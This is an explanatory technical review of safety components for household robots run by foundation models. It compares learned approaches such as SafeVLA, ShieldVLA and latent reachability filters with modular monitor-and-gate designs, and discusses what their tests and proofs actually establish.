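# Learned and Modular Safety Components for Robots When Conditions Change

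## What must a robot's safety component check, and what can change after it is built?

A robot's safety component is the part of its software that keeps it from harming people, animals and property while it works. For an industrial arm behind a fence, engineers can write down in advance nearly everything this component needs: where the arm may move, how fast, and how hard it may push. A household robot moves among people, pets, hot pans and laptops, in rooms its makers never saw, and takes its tasks in ordinary language. Researchers disagree about whether its safety should rest on one trained network or on several separate checks. Both designs face the same hazards and must cope with conditions that change after the engineers finish.

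### Robots run by pretrained models

Household robots increasingly run on foundation models, large neural networks that developers train on broad data, much of it from the internet, and then adapt to particular uses. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the roles these models can play. A model used for perception turns camera images into labels and descriptions, even of objects the robot has not seen before. A model used for planning turns a request such as "bring me a bottle of water from the kitchen" into a sequence of skills the robot already has. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction directly into robot movements, without first choosing a sequence of skills.

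*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA as three parts in sequence. A visual encoder converts each image into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction and often with the robot's joint positions. An action decoder converts the result into commands such as gripper velocities or joint torques. Together, the parts form a policy, the rule that picks the robot's next action. The policy is a conditional probability, π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), which is how likely action aₜ is, given everything observed so far and the instruction l.

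Developers fit most VLAs by behavior cloning, which adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the actions in recorded demonstrations. This objective rewards resemblance to the demonstrations and has no term for harm, so any caution the policy has comes from the demonstrations or from earlier pretraining. One widely used collection holds about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot. Kim and colleagues point out that real-world robot data rarely contain catastrophic failures.

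Current products often combine a planner with a VLA. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind system in which one model plans tasks lasting several minutes and tracks their progress, while a VLA controls a humanoid's whole body. Such robots already work in rooms that were not in their training data. The company Figure ran its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes, where the robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds. *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* (Gulf News) reports a success rate of 56 percent for whole tasks, compared with 9 percent for a comparable model without pretraining.

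*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) centers its definition of safety on protection that holds in unfamiliar situations, even when the robot cannot finish its task. Under this definition, even a robot that fails at nearly half its tasks must fail harmlessly. For example, if it abandons a request while holding a full pot, it still needs to find somewhere to put the pot down.

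### Physical, semantic and intent constraints

Physical constraints are limits on motion and force. A robot arm that loads a dishwasher must not strike a person standing next to it, drive a joint past its stop or squeeze a glass until it breaks. Engineers can express these limits as inequalities over positions, speeds and forces, and control theory has well-developed methods for enforcing them.

Semantic constraints depend on what objects and actions mean. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of water over a laptop. The path passes a collision check because the space above the laptop is empty, but water could spill on the laptop. The same path would be harmless if the arm were carrying a dry sponge. The paper's system queries a language model about each object in the scene to get up to three types of constraint: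 forbidden positions (not above the laptop), cautious behavior (moving slowly near the laptop) and a required pose (keeping the cup upright).

Recognizing some household hazards requires both kinds of knowledge. Tsai and colleagues describe a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher near the table's edge. The robot can move the lamp along a path that touches nothing and still drag the pitcher to the floor. A check on the distance between the arm and the pitcher would pass throughout the motion.

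Intent constraints come from what people want and expect. Suppose a homeowner has closed one room to the robot, and a guest asks it to fetch something from there. Fetching the object breaks no physical limit, and the object is not dangerous. The robot has to recognize that the guest may ask for errands but may not change the owner's rule. Vague requests are also difficult, because a robot told to clean up the living room can throw away things the family meant to keep.

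Kim and colleagues use the terms action safety, decision safety and human-centered safety for roughly these three areas. Physical constraints correspond closely to action safety, and semantic constraints to decision safety. Intent constraints match human-centered safety less closely, because human-centered safety also covers whether people find the robot predictable and keep trusting it over months of use. A robot that misreads what a person wants tends to make a bad plan, so Kim and colleagues assign both semantic and intent problems to a check that screens plans, and motor commands to a separate check.

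Keeping the areas apart helps because a method that works in one may fail in another. A filter that uses only distances cannot detect that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous. A language model may detect this danger but runs too slowly to prevent a collision.

### Where safety can sit

One option is to train safety into the policy itself. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) fine-tunes a VLA using a second network that estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from its current situation. Training rewards progress on the task when the estimate is that it can, and otherwise pushes the policy toward safer actions. The second network is used only during training, so the robot afterwards runs a single VLA with no separate safety check.

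Alternatively, developers can leave the policy unchanged and add one learned safety component. *VLA-Stem* (2026) takes the movements that an unchanged VLA proposes and adjusts their path and timing around obstacles. *EMBGuard* (2026) takes an image and a proposed action and outputs whether the action is risky, which of seven risk categories applies, and a description of the hazard. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a learned filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the wine bottle", so the bottle can be an obstacle in one run and an object the arm may bump in the next. Learned components are most appealing where hand-written rules fail. *HomeGuard* (2026) attributes these failures to unreliable scene descriptions and the many ways objects in a cluttered home can interact.

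A modular safety design divides the work among several checks, each with its own task and interface, so that engineers can test and replace them one at a time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes semantic, physical and operational safeguards stacked like slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. Separate parts may still depend on one another. In CORE, the system Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues built in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a vision-language model reads the scene and proposes rules, such as keeping away from the area around a wet-floor sign. A second network then finds the sign in the image, and a mathematical safety filter keeps the robot out of the resulting zone. Each part relies on the one before it, and Brunke and colleagues' system has a similar chain. *Safe-SAGE* (2026) describes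 a safety filter for walking robots. The filter treats different kinds of obstacle differently and adds social norms to obstacle avoidance.

These systems differ less in ambition than in which hazards they leave out.

| System | Where safety sits | Constraints covered |
|---|---|---|
| Tayal and Nambi | In the policy | Mostly physical; fragile objects and dangerous equipment in some test environments |
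| *VLA-Stem* | One learned component | Physical |
| *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* | One learned component | Physical, for objects named in an instruction |
| *EMBGuard* | One learned component | Semantic |
| Brunke and colleagues | Language model and safety filter | Physical and semantic |
| Ravichandran and colleagues | Vision-language model and safety filter | Semantic, as zones to stay out of |
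| *Safe-SAGE* | Safety filter with labeled obstacles | Physical, with some semantic distinctions and social norms |

Safe-SAGE comes closest to addressing all three kinds of constraint (physical, semantic and intent), but only for walking past people and objects, and it does not work out what a particular person wants done. Kim and colleagues likewise find that most add-ons cover one kind of safety or a narrow subset. A single learned module for all three is therefore largely a proposal, as is the complete modular design that Kim and colleagues would use instead.

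### Verified and tested

Verifying a component means proving that it has a stated property under stated assumptions, while testing it means running it and counting what goes wrong. Researchers in this field use the word "safe" for both kinds of evidence, although they support different conclusions.

The typical proof concerns a safe set, the states within which a filter tries to keep the robot. Brunke and colleagues use a filter with a theoretical guarantee that a robot starting inside the set stays there. The guarantee takes the set as given, so if the language model fails to list the laptop as a hazard, the cup can pass over the keyboard without contradicting the proof. CORE has a weaker guarantee that explicitly allows for failure. The robot stays in the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted failure rate. The derivation assumes, among other things, that engineers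 know the robot's equations of motion and that its perception marks a dangerous zone before the robot enters it.

Trials suggest the weak assumption is that the boundary is correct. Tsai and colleagues note that in 30 runs of CORE on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. They also cite an arm that had to stop while carrying water. When its motion model left out the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. A proof based on that model would not have covered the spill. When the model included the liquid, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the tilt fell to 5.3 degrees.

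The evidence for ShieldVLA's safety comes from tests, although the method borrows from the theory behind such proofs. An exact version of its second network would identify every situation from which the robot can remain safe. The trained version contains errors, so Tayal and Nambi report safety as a measured result. The safety evidence for Google DeepMind's planner also comes from tests. Hansen and Xu (2026) found in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and resumes once the area is clear. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on it for safety-critical work.

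### What can change

Proofs depend on their assumptions, and tests depend on the conditions the testers chose. A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a component was built or trained for and the conditions it is used in. A single kitchen robot can face several kinds of shift.

Environment shift is a change in what the robot sees and touches. For example, if the owner replaces a warm ceiling lamp with a cold white one, every surface has a new color in the camera image. Task shift is a change in what the robot is asked to do, such as carrying hot soup to the table in the same kitchen where it has only ever loaded the dishwasher. Requirement shift is a change in what counts as safe. If a child with a peanut allergy moves in, the household may decide that no knife used for peanut butter may touch the child's plate. A movement that was acceptable when the robot made sandwiches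 yesterday is then dangerous, even though the kitchen and the chore are the same.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of robustness tests for VLAs, found that small changes caused large drops in success overall, but that the models were relatively resilient to new lighting and backgrounds. Rewording the instruction lowered success by about 25 points on average, the second smallest drop, because the models relied less on the instruction than expected and took cues about the task from the scene. Such a policy could keep doing a familiar task when someone asks for a new one. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) points to evidence that a model can cope with each of several changes alone but fail when they are combined.

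Changes to a robot's environment and changes to its task can overlap. *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs* (2026) separates visual changes, which alter what the robot observes at the start, from behavioral changes, which alter the best action. A chair in the robot's usual path is both a visual and a behavioral change, even though nobody has given the robot a new task.

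*Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) gives a small demonstration of requirement shift. Researchers told a wheeled robot during operation to stay out of an area marked with caution tape, and in another run to "avoid the dog toys and the laundry". The robot's mapping system alone could not detect the taped-off area as something to avoid. Context can also change a specific rule while the general one stays the same. The CORE paper gives the example of a hallway that calls for different behavior when it is crowded, when it is empty and during an emergency.

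A safety check can itself cause a shift, called an intervention-induced shift, when its corrections push the robot into positions that the policy never learned to handle.

### Why a trained network can be confidently wrong

A network that classifies hazards ends by turning raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. For example, raw scores of 5 for "harmless" and 0 for "hazardous" become 99.3 and 0.7 percent. This step does not check whether the input resembles those the network was trained on.

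Suppose such a network has learned to recognize hot stoves by their flames and glowing coils, and the robot proposes to set a soft toy on a glass hob that someone switched off a minute ago. Because the hob is flat and black, the network may represent it much as it represents a black worktop, and so give "harmless" a similarly high score. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) found that this kind of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs causes more misplaced confidence than extrapolation far beyond familiar inputs. They also found that pretraining reduces the overlap, which counts in favor of foundation models.

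Confidence often falls on strange inputs, but a safety component may still fail to rate them as unusually dangerous. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions tend to drift toward a constant as inputs move away from the training data, and that the constant is often close to the best guess one could make without looking at the input. If 95 of every 100 training examples were harmless, that guess would be a 5 percent risk, and the network would rate a bizarre situation about as dangerous as an average one. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) found a related problem in VLAs, whose confidence did not reliably match how often they succeeded.

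Kim and colleagues argue that a single learned guardrail remains fragile as environments, tasks and requirements change, and that robots need separate checks outside the main model. Tayal and Nambi instead put safety inside the policy. Across five test environments, their method had a 57 percent lower tally of safety violations than SafeVLA, an earlier method that also trains safety into the policy, and a higher task success rate. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this type of training makes safety a soft objective, with no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while the robot is running.

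## How does a single learned safety component work?

A learned safety component learns what is dangerous from examples instead of written limits. Whether the component is part of the policy or separate from it, training it requires a number for how dangerous a situation is. The main methods differ in where that number comes from and in whether it measures harm that has already happened or predicts harm the robot can no longer avoid.

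### Training with a budget for violations

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, took a policy that could already find and pick up objects in simulated houses and trained it further by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to a high one. Here the policy earned its reward by completing the task. The simulator also recorded a separate cost whenever something unsafe happened. The aim was to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the average cost within a budget:

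maximize E[Σₜ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

E is the average over many episodes, each one attempt at a task. The reward and cost at step t are rₜ and cₜ, and b is the budget. The discount γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps slightly less weight. Researchers call a problem of this form a constrained Markov decision process.

In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Zhang and colleagues defined two cost functions. The object cost is 1 for any step in which one object shifts or turns by more than a set amount, and 2 if several objects do. The robot cost is 1 for any step in which the robot hits something that could damage its hardware. The published version describes costs for five hazards: getting stuck in a corner, hitting an obstacle that has just left the camera's view, disturbing a group of fragile objects, knocking down an unstable object, and touching dangerous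 equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation has a cost of 1, and the training algorithm adds the five costs into one total.

Reinforcement learning has no direct way to obey a hard limit, so Zhang and colleagues used the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a price. If J_r is the expected reward and J_c the expected cost, the problem becomes:

min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_r + λ(J_c − b)

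The multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy under the current penalty and updating the penalty by the rule λ ← λ + α(J_c − b), where α is a small step size, J_c is the average cost per episode, and b is the budget. In the object-finding task, the budget was about 2.3 and the step size 0.035. If the robot averaged 12 violations per episode, one update would raise λ by 0.035 × (12 − 2.3), or about 0.34. The penalty rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls when it is below.

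A fixed penalty worked less well than an adjustable one. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted 1 from the reward for each violation, the robot found its object in 75 percent of episodes and averaged 4.8 violations. With the adjustable penalty, it succeeded in 86.5 percent and averaged 1.9. The limit on violations has no effect after training because, as Li and colleagues point out, SafeVLA adds no filter when the robot is deployed.

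### What an average allows

Zhang and colleagues first formulated the problem as requiring every episode to be free of violations. Reinforcement learning cannot solve that version directly, so they replaced it with the limit on the average, which is much weaker. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and each violation has a cost of 1, ignoring the discount. A robot that commits one violation in every ten episodes has an average cost of 0.1 and meets the budget. A robot that commits no violations for 99 episodes and then ten in the hundredth also meets it.

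The budgets in the experiments were also generous. Zhang and colleagues set each one at 20 percent of the violations recorded for FLaRe, an earlier method that trains only for task success, on the same task. For fetching an object from another room, the budget was about 8.7 violations per episode. The trained robot averaged 8.1, so it satisfied its constraint while still bumping into things several times per episode.

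Compared with FLaRe, the average cost fell from 12.4 to 1.9 for finding an object, from 7.1 to 0.4 for picking one up, and from 43.4 to 8.1 for fetching. The published abstract gives an average reduction of 83.58 percent, although the three reductions in the paper's main table average about 87 percent. Task success rose slightly on all three tasks. The policy was tested in houses it had not seen, but the simulator and the kinds of hazard were the same as in training.

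The rare bad episodes also improved, although the constraint did not require it. In one set of test episodes, FLaRe's worst had a cost of more than 350, while none of SafeVLA's exceeded 10. Zhang and colleagues also found that SafeVLA's failed episodes were about as safe as its successful ones, which matters for a household robot that often fails. They concluded that safety no longer depended on success, but the evidence is borderline. The correlation between cost and success was −0.18 (p = 0.014), which is significant at the usual 5 percent threshold but not at the stricter 1 percent threshold they chose.

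*SafeDojo* (2026), by a separate team, reported a smaller benefit from applying SafeVLA's training method to a simulated robot arm working around obstacles on a table. The arm completed its task without a collision in 45.0 percent of episodes, up from 39.0 percent before the training. The paper's own method reached 53.3 percent. It also uses a Lagrangian penalty, but trains the policy inside a network that generates video of each action's predicted result.

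Lagrangian training can also be sensitive to the starting value of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the safety penalty. On one task, *SafeDojo* reports collision-free success of 38 percent when the multiplier started at 0.1, 58 percent at 0.2, and 26 percent at 0.6. The algorithm adjusts the multiplier during training, but these runs had at most 100 policy updates, too few to erase the effect of a poor starting value.

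### The reachability value

A cost records a violation only when it happens, which may be some time after the robot could last have avoided it. If a robot has pulled a tablecloth hard enough to tip a vase, the vase will break whatever the robot does next, but the cost stays at zero until the vase lands. The second network in ShieldVLA (Tayal and Nambi, September 2026) is meant to give an earlier warning.

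The method starts from a safety margin ℓ(s), a number that is positive when state s is safe and negative when it violates a constraint. For a robot that must stay 30 centimeters from obstacles, the margin could be its distance to the nearest obstacle minus 30 centimeters. The reachability value is the worst margin the robot will meet from now on if it acts as safely as possible:

V(s) = max over policies of the minimum over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ), starting from s₀ = s

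If V(s) is negative, every available course of action leads to a violation. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that traditionally requires the robot's equations of motion. ShieldVLA instead learns the value from experience, using a discounted safety Bellman equation. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a state through the value of the state that follows it:

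V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over actions of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the next state. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds rewards over time, so high rewards can offset low ones. The minimum in this equation keeps the lower of the present margin and the future value, so later safe states cannot cancel a violation. The discount gives some weight to the present margin, which ensures that repeated updates converge to a single answer.

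A small example shows how the warning travels backward. Suppose a robot passes through three states with margins of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, has no other path available, and remains in the last state. With a discount of 0.9, the values are:

- Last state: 0.1 × (−0.1) + 0.9 × (−0.1) = −0.1
- Middle state: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × min(0.2, −0.1) = 0.02 − 0.09 = −0.07
- First state: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min(0.5, −0.07) = 0.05 − 0.063 = −0.013

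The first state has a comfortable margin of 0.5, but the equation gives it a negative value, which indicates danger two steps before the violation.

The discount also limits how early the warning can come. If the robot spent one more step at a margin of 0.5 before the first state, the value there would be 0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.013), or about 0.04, which is positive even though the robot is just as certain to fail. With a discount of 0.99, the same sequence would give a warning up to 18 steps ahead. So when actions have predictable results, a negative value, if computed exactly, means that failure is unavoidable, but a small positive value does not rule out a later failure. Tayal and Nambi used 0.99 in four of their five test environments and 0.95 in the other.

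A partial remedy is to treat small positive values as dangerous too. In a simulated car task, Tayal and Nambi raised the threshold for "safe" from 0 to 0.15. The average cost fell from 4.24 to 0.08, while the success rate hardly changed (42 and 41 percent). Those figures may be optimistic, because the paper's main results show a cost of 1.3 on the same task with a stricter threshold of 0.2.

### How ShieldVLA uses the value

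The second network, called a critic, estimates the reachability value of the action that the policy currently prefers. When this value is above the threshold, the algorithm updates the policy only to increase task reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy only to raise the reachability value of the preferred action. Tayal and Nambi call this switch a gate.

The gate addresses a weakness of the Lagrangian penalty, which applies everywhere and can make a robot overly cautious even in an empty hallway. ShieldVLA still keeps an average budget. It strengthens its safety updates when the average cost per episode is too high, but applies them only to situations that the critic has flagged.

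To test the gate separately, Tayal and Nambi trained a wheeled robot with the same critic but used the critic's estimates as an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. Using the gate instead of the penalty raised safe success from 33 to 54 percent but lowered the cost only from 7.8 to 6.9. On this task, the gate mainly helped the robot complete its work and improved safety only modestly.

### Scoring danger with a vision-language model

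The critic needs a margin for every camera image, but nobody has labeled millions of robot images for danger. Tayal and Nambi produced the margins with a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about pictures. They gave it a rubric, a list of separate questions with a described scale for each, because a single safety rating from 1 to 10 mixes unrelated dangers and tends to be inconsistent between scenes.

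The rubric for household scenes has five items, each with a score from 0 to 1 and a fixed weight:

- Being stuck or colliding in a tight space (weight 3)
- Touching or nearly touching a dangerous object (weight 5)
- Hitting something that has left the camera's view (weight 2)
- Disturbing fragile or stacked objects (weight 4)
- Destabilizing something precariously placed (weight 5)

Suppose the robot bumps a shelf, shifting one glass and leaving another closer to the edge. The model might score 0.3 for tight space, 0.6 for fragile objects, 0.6 for precarious objects, and 0 for the rest. The weighted total is 0.9 + 2.4 + 3.0 = 6.3 out of a possible 19. A simple statistical fit then converts totals into margins, based only on whether anything unsafe happened in each recorded episode.

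These scores are weak evidence about any single image. When Tayal and Nambi compared images from unsafe and safe household episodes, the score ranked the image from the unsafe episode as more dangerous about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is a somewhat unfair test of the rubric, since most images from an episode with one accident show nothing wrong. On the wheeled robot, where the simulator supplied true distances, the figure was 51 percent for images taken shortly before contact. It rose to 61 percent after a larger model examined wrongly ranked pairs and proposed two more questions.

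Even a noisy graded score can be more useful than a plain record of collisions. When a collision record replaced the rubric, safe success fell from 54 to 31 percent for the wheeled robot and from 45 to 25 percent for a robot arm. Both robots also had fewer violations, so the collision record had made them overcautious. But when the task was fetching objects in a house, the same change raised safe success from 49 to 60 percent and also increased violations. The rubric therefore changes the balance between caution and usefulness, and its advantage depends on the task.

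### ShieldVLA's results under training conditions

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA and with VisionCBF, a filter that uses camera images to check actions while the robot runs. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot reached its goal without a violation. Each cell below gives this safe success rate, followed by the average cost per episode.

| Simulated task | No safety training | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
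|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car seen from above | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 18%, 1.31 | 32%, 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot in a cluttered room | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 38%, 12.1 | 54%, 6.90 |
| Navigation in a house | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 24%, 1.22 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Fetching in a house | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 18%, 6.34 | 49%, 5.50 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 29%, 6.80 | 45%, 3.50 |

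ShieldVLA had the highest safe success and a lower cost than SafeVLA on all five tasks. The reductions in cost range from 21 percent for house navigation to 74 percent for the arm. They average about 47 percent in this table, although the paper's summary reports 57 percent. The navigation result is the least certain, because ShieldVLA's cost was only 0.38 lower than SafeVLA's and varied by about 0.23 between training runs.

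VisionCBF had a slightly lower cost than ShieldVLA in house navigation, but it reached the goal safely in only 24 percent of episodes. A robot that hardly moves will usually have a low cost, so the cost means little without the success rate.

ShieldVLA still failed or committed a violation in about a third of navigation episodes and half of fetching episodes, far more than a household would accept. All the tests took place in simulators.

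### Learned filters beside the policy

A learned safety filter keeps running after training, unlike ShieldVLA's critic. Some filters can correct both a trained policy and a person controlling the robot by hand.

*VLA-Stem* converts each short burst of movement that a VLA proposes into a path. A small second network receives this path, the robot's joint positions, and the location and size of each nearby obstacle, and outputs the actual movement. Training rewards the network for completing the task and staying near the proposed path, and penalizes collisions. It starts without obstacles, then uses fixed ones, and finally moving ones. The robot may leave the path or wait, as long as it later continues forward.

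In six simulated settings with obstacles, the robot with the learned filter completed its task without a collision in 52.8 percent of episodes. The strongest alternative, a hand-built mathematical filter from *VLSA*, achieved 23.7 percent. The gap in collisions was smaller, with collisions in about 21 percent of episodes for the learned filter and 29 percent for the *VLSA* filter, so much of the learned filter's advantage came from the robot finishing its task after avoiding an obstacle. The learned filter also depends on a separate component to measure the obstacles, and it receives them as a list of boxes, which cannot describe a spill.

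*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a latent safety filter for hazards of that kind. The filter relies on a world model, a network that learns to predict the results of the robot's actions. One part compresses the camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state, z. Another predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed action. Training needs only recordings of the robot's images and actions, so engineers do not have to write equations for a soft bag full of loose candy.

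People label which images show a failure, such as candy on the table. From these labels, a small classifier learns to give safe latent states a positive margin and failed ones a negative margin. It recognizes only failures that are already visible.

Nakamura and colleagues predict failures with the same kind of Bellman equation as ShieldVLA, but with the latent state in place of s. The algorithm trains inside the world model. It starts from a recorded image, tries actions, and uses the world model to predict the results, so it can explore thousands of failures without causing real ones. Training produces a reachability value and a safety policy that always chooses the action with the highest value.

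While the robot works, the filter uses the world model to predict the state one step after the proposed action. If the value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. In the hardware tests, this check ran 15 times per second.

### What the latent filter achieved

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with one obstacle, where they could calculate the exact set of doomed states and check the filter against it. Using only images and the car's heading, the filter wrongly classified 0.3 percent of states as safe and 2.1 percent as unsafe. The learned safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting points where a perfect controller could do so. A version with access to the true positions and equations succeeded from 246, so working from images reduced the success rate only slightly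 in this simple setting.

The next test involved a hazard that is harder to express as a distance. A simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones, and it was allowed to touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the reachability value turned negative at step 14, when the blocks had just begun to tip, while the classifier detected the problem at step 28, when they had fallen.

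Over 50 attempts, the filter reduced topplings from 36 to 20 percent and raised safe success from 64 to 80 percent. Nakamura and colleagues also tried a filter that used the same world model and classifier but estimated the chance of a future violation. It allowed topplings in 28 percent of attempts with a loose threshold and 22 percent with a stricter one, but the arm failed to finish 70 percent of its attempts under the stricter threshold.

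In a hardware test, a Franka robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The training data included 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of successful grasps and 150 of deliberate spills. When a human operator gripped the closed end of the bag and pulled up sharply, the filter overrode the movement. It slowed the operator's side-to-side movements and did not interfere when the operator lifted the bag by its open end.

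The same filter then supervised two policies trained by imitation. One had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, which never showed that its way of lifting could cause a spill. The filter reduced its spills from 11 in 15 runs to 4, a drop of 63.6 percent. Three of those four spills involved less than 5 percent of the candy, whereas the policy often lost most of the bag without the filter. The other policy had learned a safe grasp and dropped a single Skittle in its 15 runs, with or without the filter.

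These trials show that a learned filter can prevent a real hazard that nobody has described with equations, but the trials cover one object, one kind of failure and few runs. Nakamura and colleagues note that even a perfectly calculated value would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. When they trained the car's world model without any right turns, the filter treated failure as unavoidable wherever escaping it required a right turn. That error made the filter too cautious, but *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports that such filters can also be too optimistic in unfamiliar states.

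### What one shared representation gains and loses

The main advantage of a single learned representation is that it can cover hazards that simple geometry can't describe. Whether a bag will spill depends on where the arm grips it, how fast it pulls and how the contents shift. A rule about distance would either forbid the arm to touch the bag or miss the spill. The latent filter handles toppling and spilling the same way. To add a new visible failure, engineers would collect and label examples instead of writing a new model of the physics. Later filters can take the constraint as an instruction while the robot is running.

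However, engineers cannot set, test or repair each constraint separately. SafeVLA combines violations from all five hazards into one total, with one weight in training, so an improvement in a common hazard can hide a decline in a rare one. Compared with FLaRe, violations in corners fell from 7.79 to 0.54 per episode, while contact with dangerous equipment, such as stoves, rose from 0.020 to 0.065. This increase contradicts Zhang and colleagues' statement that every category improved, although both equipment figures are small and chance may explain part of the difference. The total fell by 85 percent, so a developer who looked only at the total would have missed the increase. Correcting it would mean retraining the whole policy and then testing all five hazards again.

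Equal costs make the problem worse. SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 to both brushing against a wall and touching a live wire. Zhang and colleagues chose equal costs for simplicity and acknowledge that real use would require weighting costs by severity.

Learned components also need examples of the harm they must prevent, and the worst harms are the rarest. Suppose a robot would cause a catastrophe once in 10,000 episodes. SafeVLA's shorter training runs lasted 15 million steps. If no episode exceeded 600 steps, the limit in the tests, that is at least 25,000 episodes. In 25,000 episodes, the catastrophe would occur two or three times. If each occurrence had a cost of 1, it would add 0.0001 to the average cost per episode, which is allowed to reach 2.3, so training would do almost nothing to prevent it. A test of 200 episodes would have about a 2 percent chance of including the catastrophe.

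Researchers make dangerous situations more common in training. Zhang and colleagues filled their simulated houses with narrow corners, fragile collections and objects balanced on edges. When they trained the same method in simple single rooms without these hazards, violations rose from 1.9 to 5.0 per episode and success fell from 86.5 to 64.5 percent. *SafeDojo* used 750 simulated recordings with collisions and 750 without for each group of four tasks. For its real robot, it added only collision-free demonstrations, because real collisions can break the arm.

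This works for accidents that developers can simulate realistically or stage without serious harm. Nakamura and colleagues could spill candy 150 times to collect examples, but nobody could do the same with a robot scalding a child. ShieldVLA needs fewer labeled accidents because it relies on a vision-language model's general knowledge, but its critic still learns the boundary between safe and unsafe only from situations that the policy visits. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that engineers have to choose the gate's threshold by hand where unsafe events are very rare.

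## How do separate safety checks work, and what is proved about them?

In a modular safety design, engineers can write some rules directly, such as one that keeps a robot from carrying a hot pan near children, without first collecting examples of burns. They can also test or replace one check without retraining the others. Several of these checks come with mathematical proofs, but each proof covers a calculation whose inputs usually come from learned networks, so its practical value depends on how accurately those networks describe the scene.

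### Monitors and two gates

Kim and colleagues propose a set of monitors that estimate risk from the outputs of the robot's perception, planning and control. One monitor might compare the camera's detections with a depth sensor's readings. Another might use a separate language model to check whether a plan makes sense, or calculate whether a command would drive a joint past its limit.

Two gates act on these estimates. The decision gate checks a plan before the robot starts it. If the risk is too high, the gate blocks the plan, and the robot makes a new one or asks the user for clarification. The action gate checks motor commands during execution and can slow, redirect or stop a movement, whatever plan it belongs to.

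The safety checks are separate because mistakes can be detected at different times. A check can reject a plan to put a metal bowl in a microwave before the arm moves, but recognizing the danger may take a large, slow model. Carrying a cup across the kitchen can be a good plan until somebody bumps the arm, and then the robot has to correct its motion within a fraction of a second.

Kim and colleagues call for two forms of modularity. External modularity means the checks work independently of the foundation models they supervise. The checks should share no parameters, training objectives or optimization procedures with those models, and as little training data as possible, because components developed in the same way can make the same mistakes. Internal modularity means dividing the work among separate, replaceable checks.

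The paper's main example is a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze with the pan in its hand. In the proposed design, a monitor turns the hazard into a zone that moves with the child. Because the pan is hot, the required clearance is 1.0 meter, compared with 0.3 meters if collision were the only risk. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it outside the zone, and otherwise rejects the plan or asks a person. If the robot continues, the action gate slows it and reroutes it to a more distant spot to put the pan down.

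This only works if the monitor passes on enough detail. The action gate can steer the robot around a zone if it knows the zone's position and size, but with only a risk score it could do little more than stop the robot or let it continue. Kim and colleagues apply the same idea to a warehouse robot in poor light. The robot's monitor describes the uncertainty about an object's position as an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere). The action gate adds a margin of 8 centimeters in the direction where the estimate is least certain and 2 centimeters where it is most certain.

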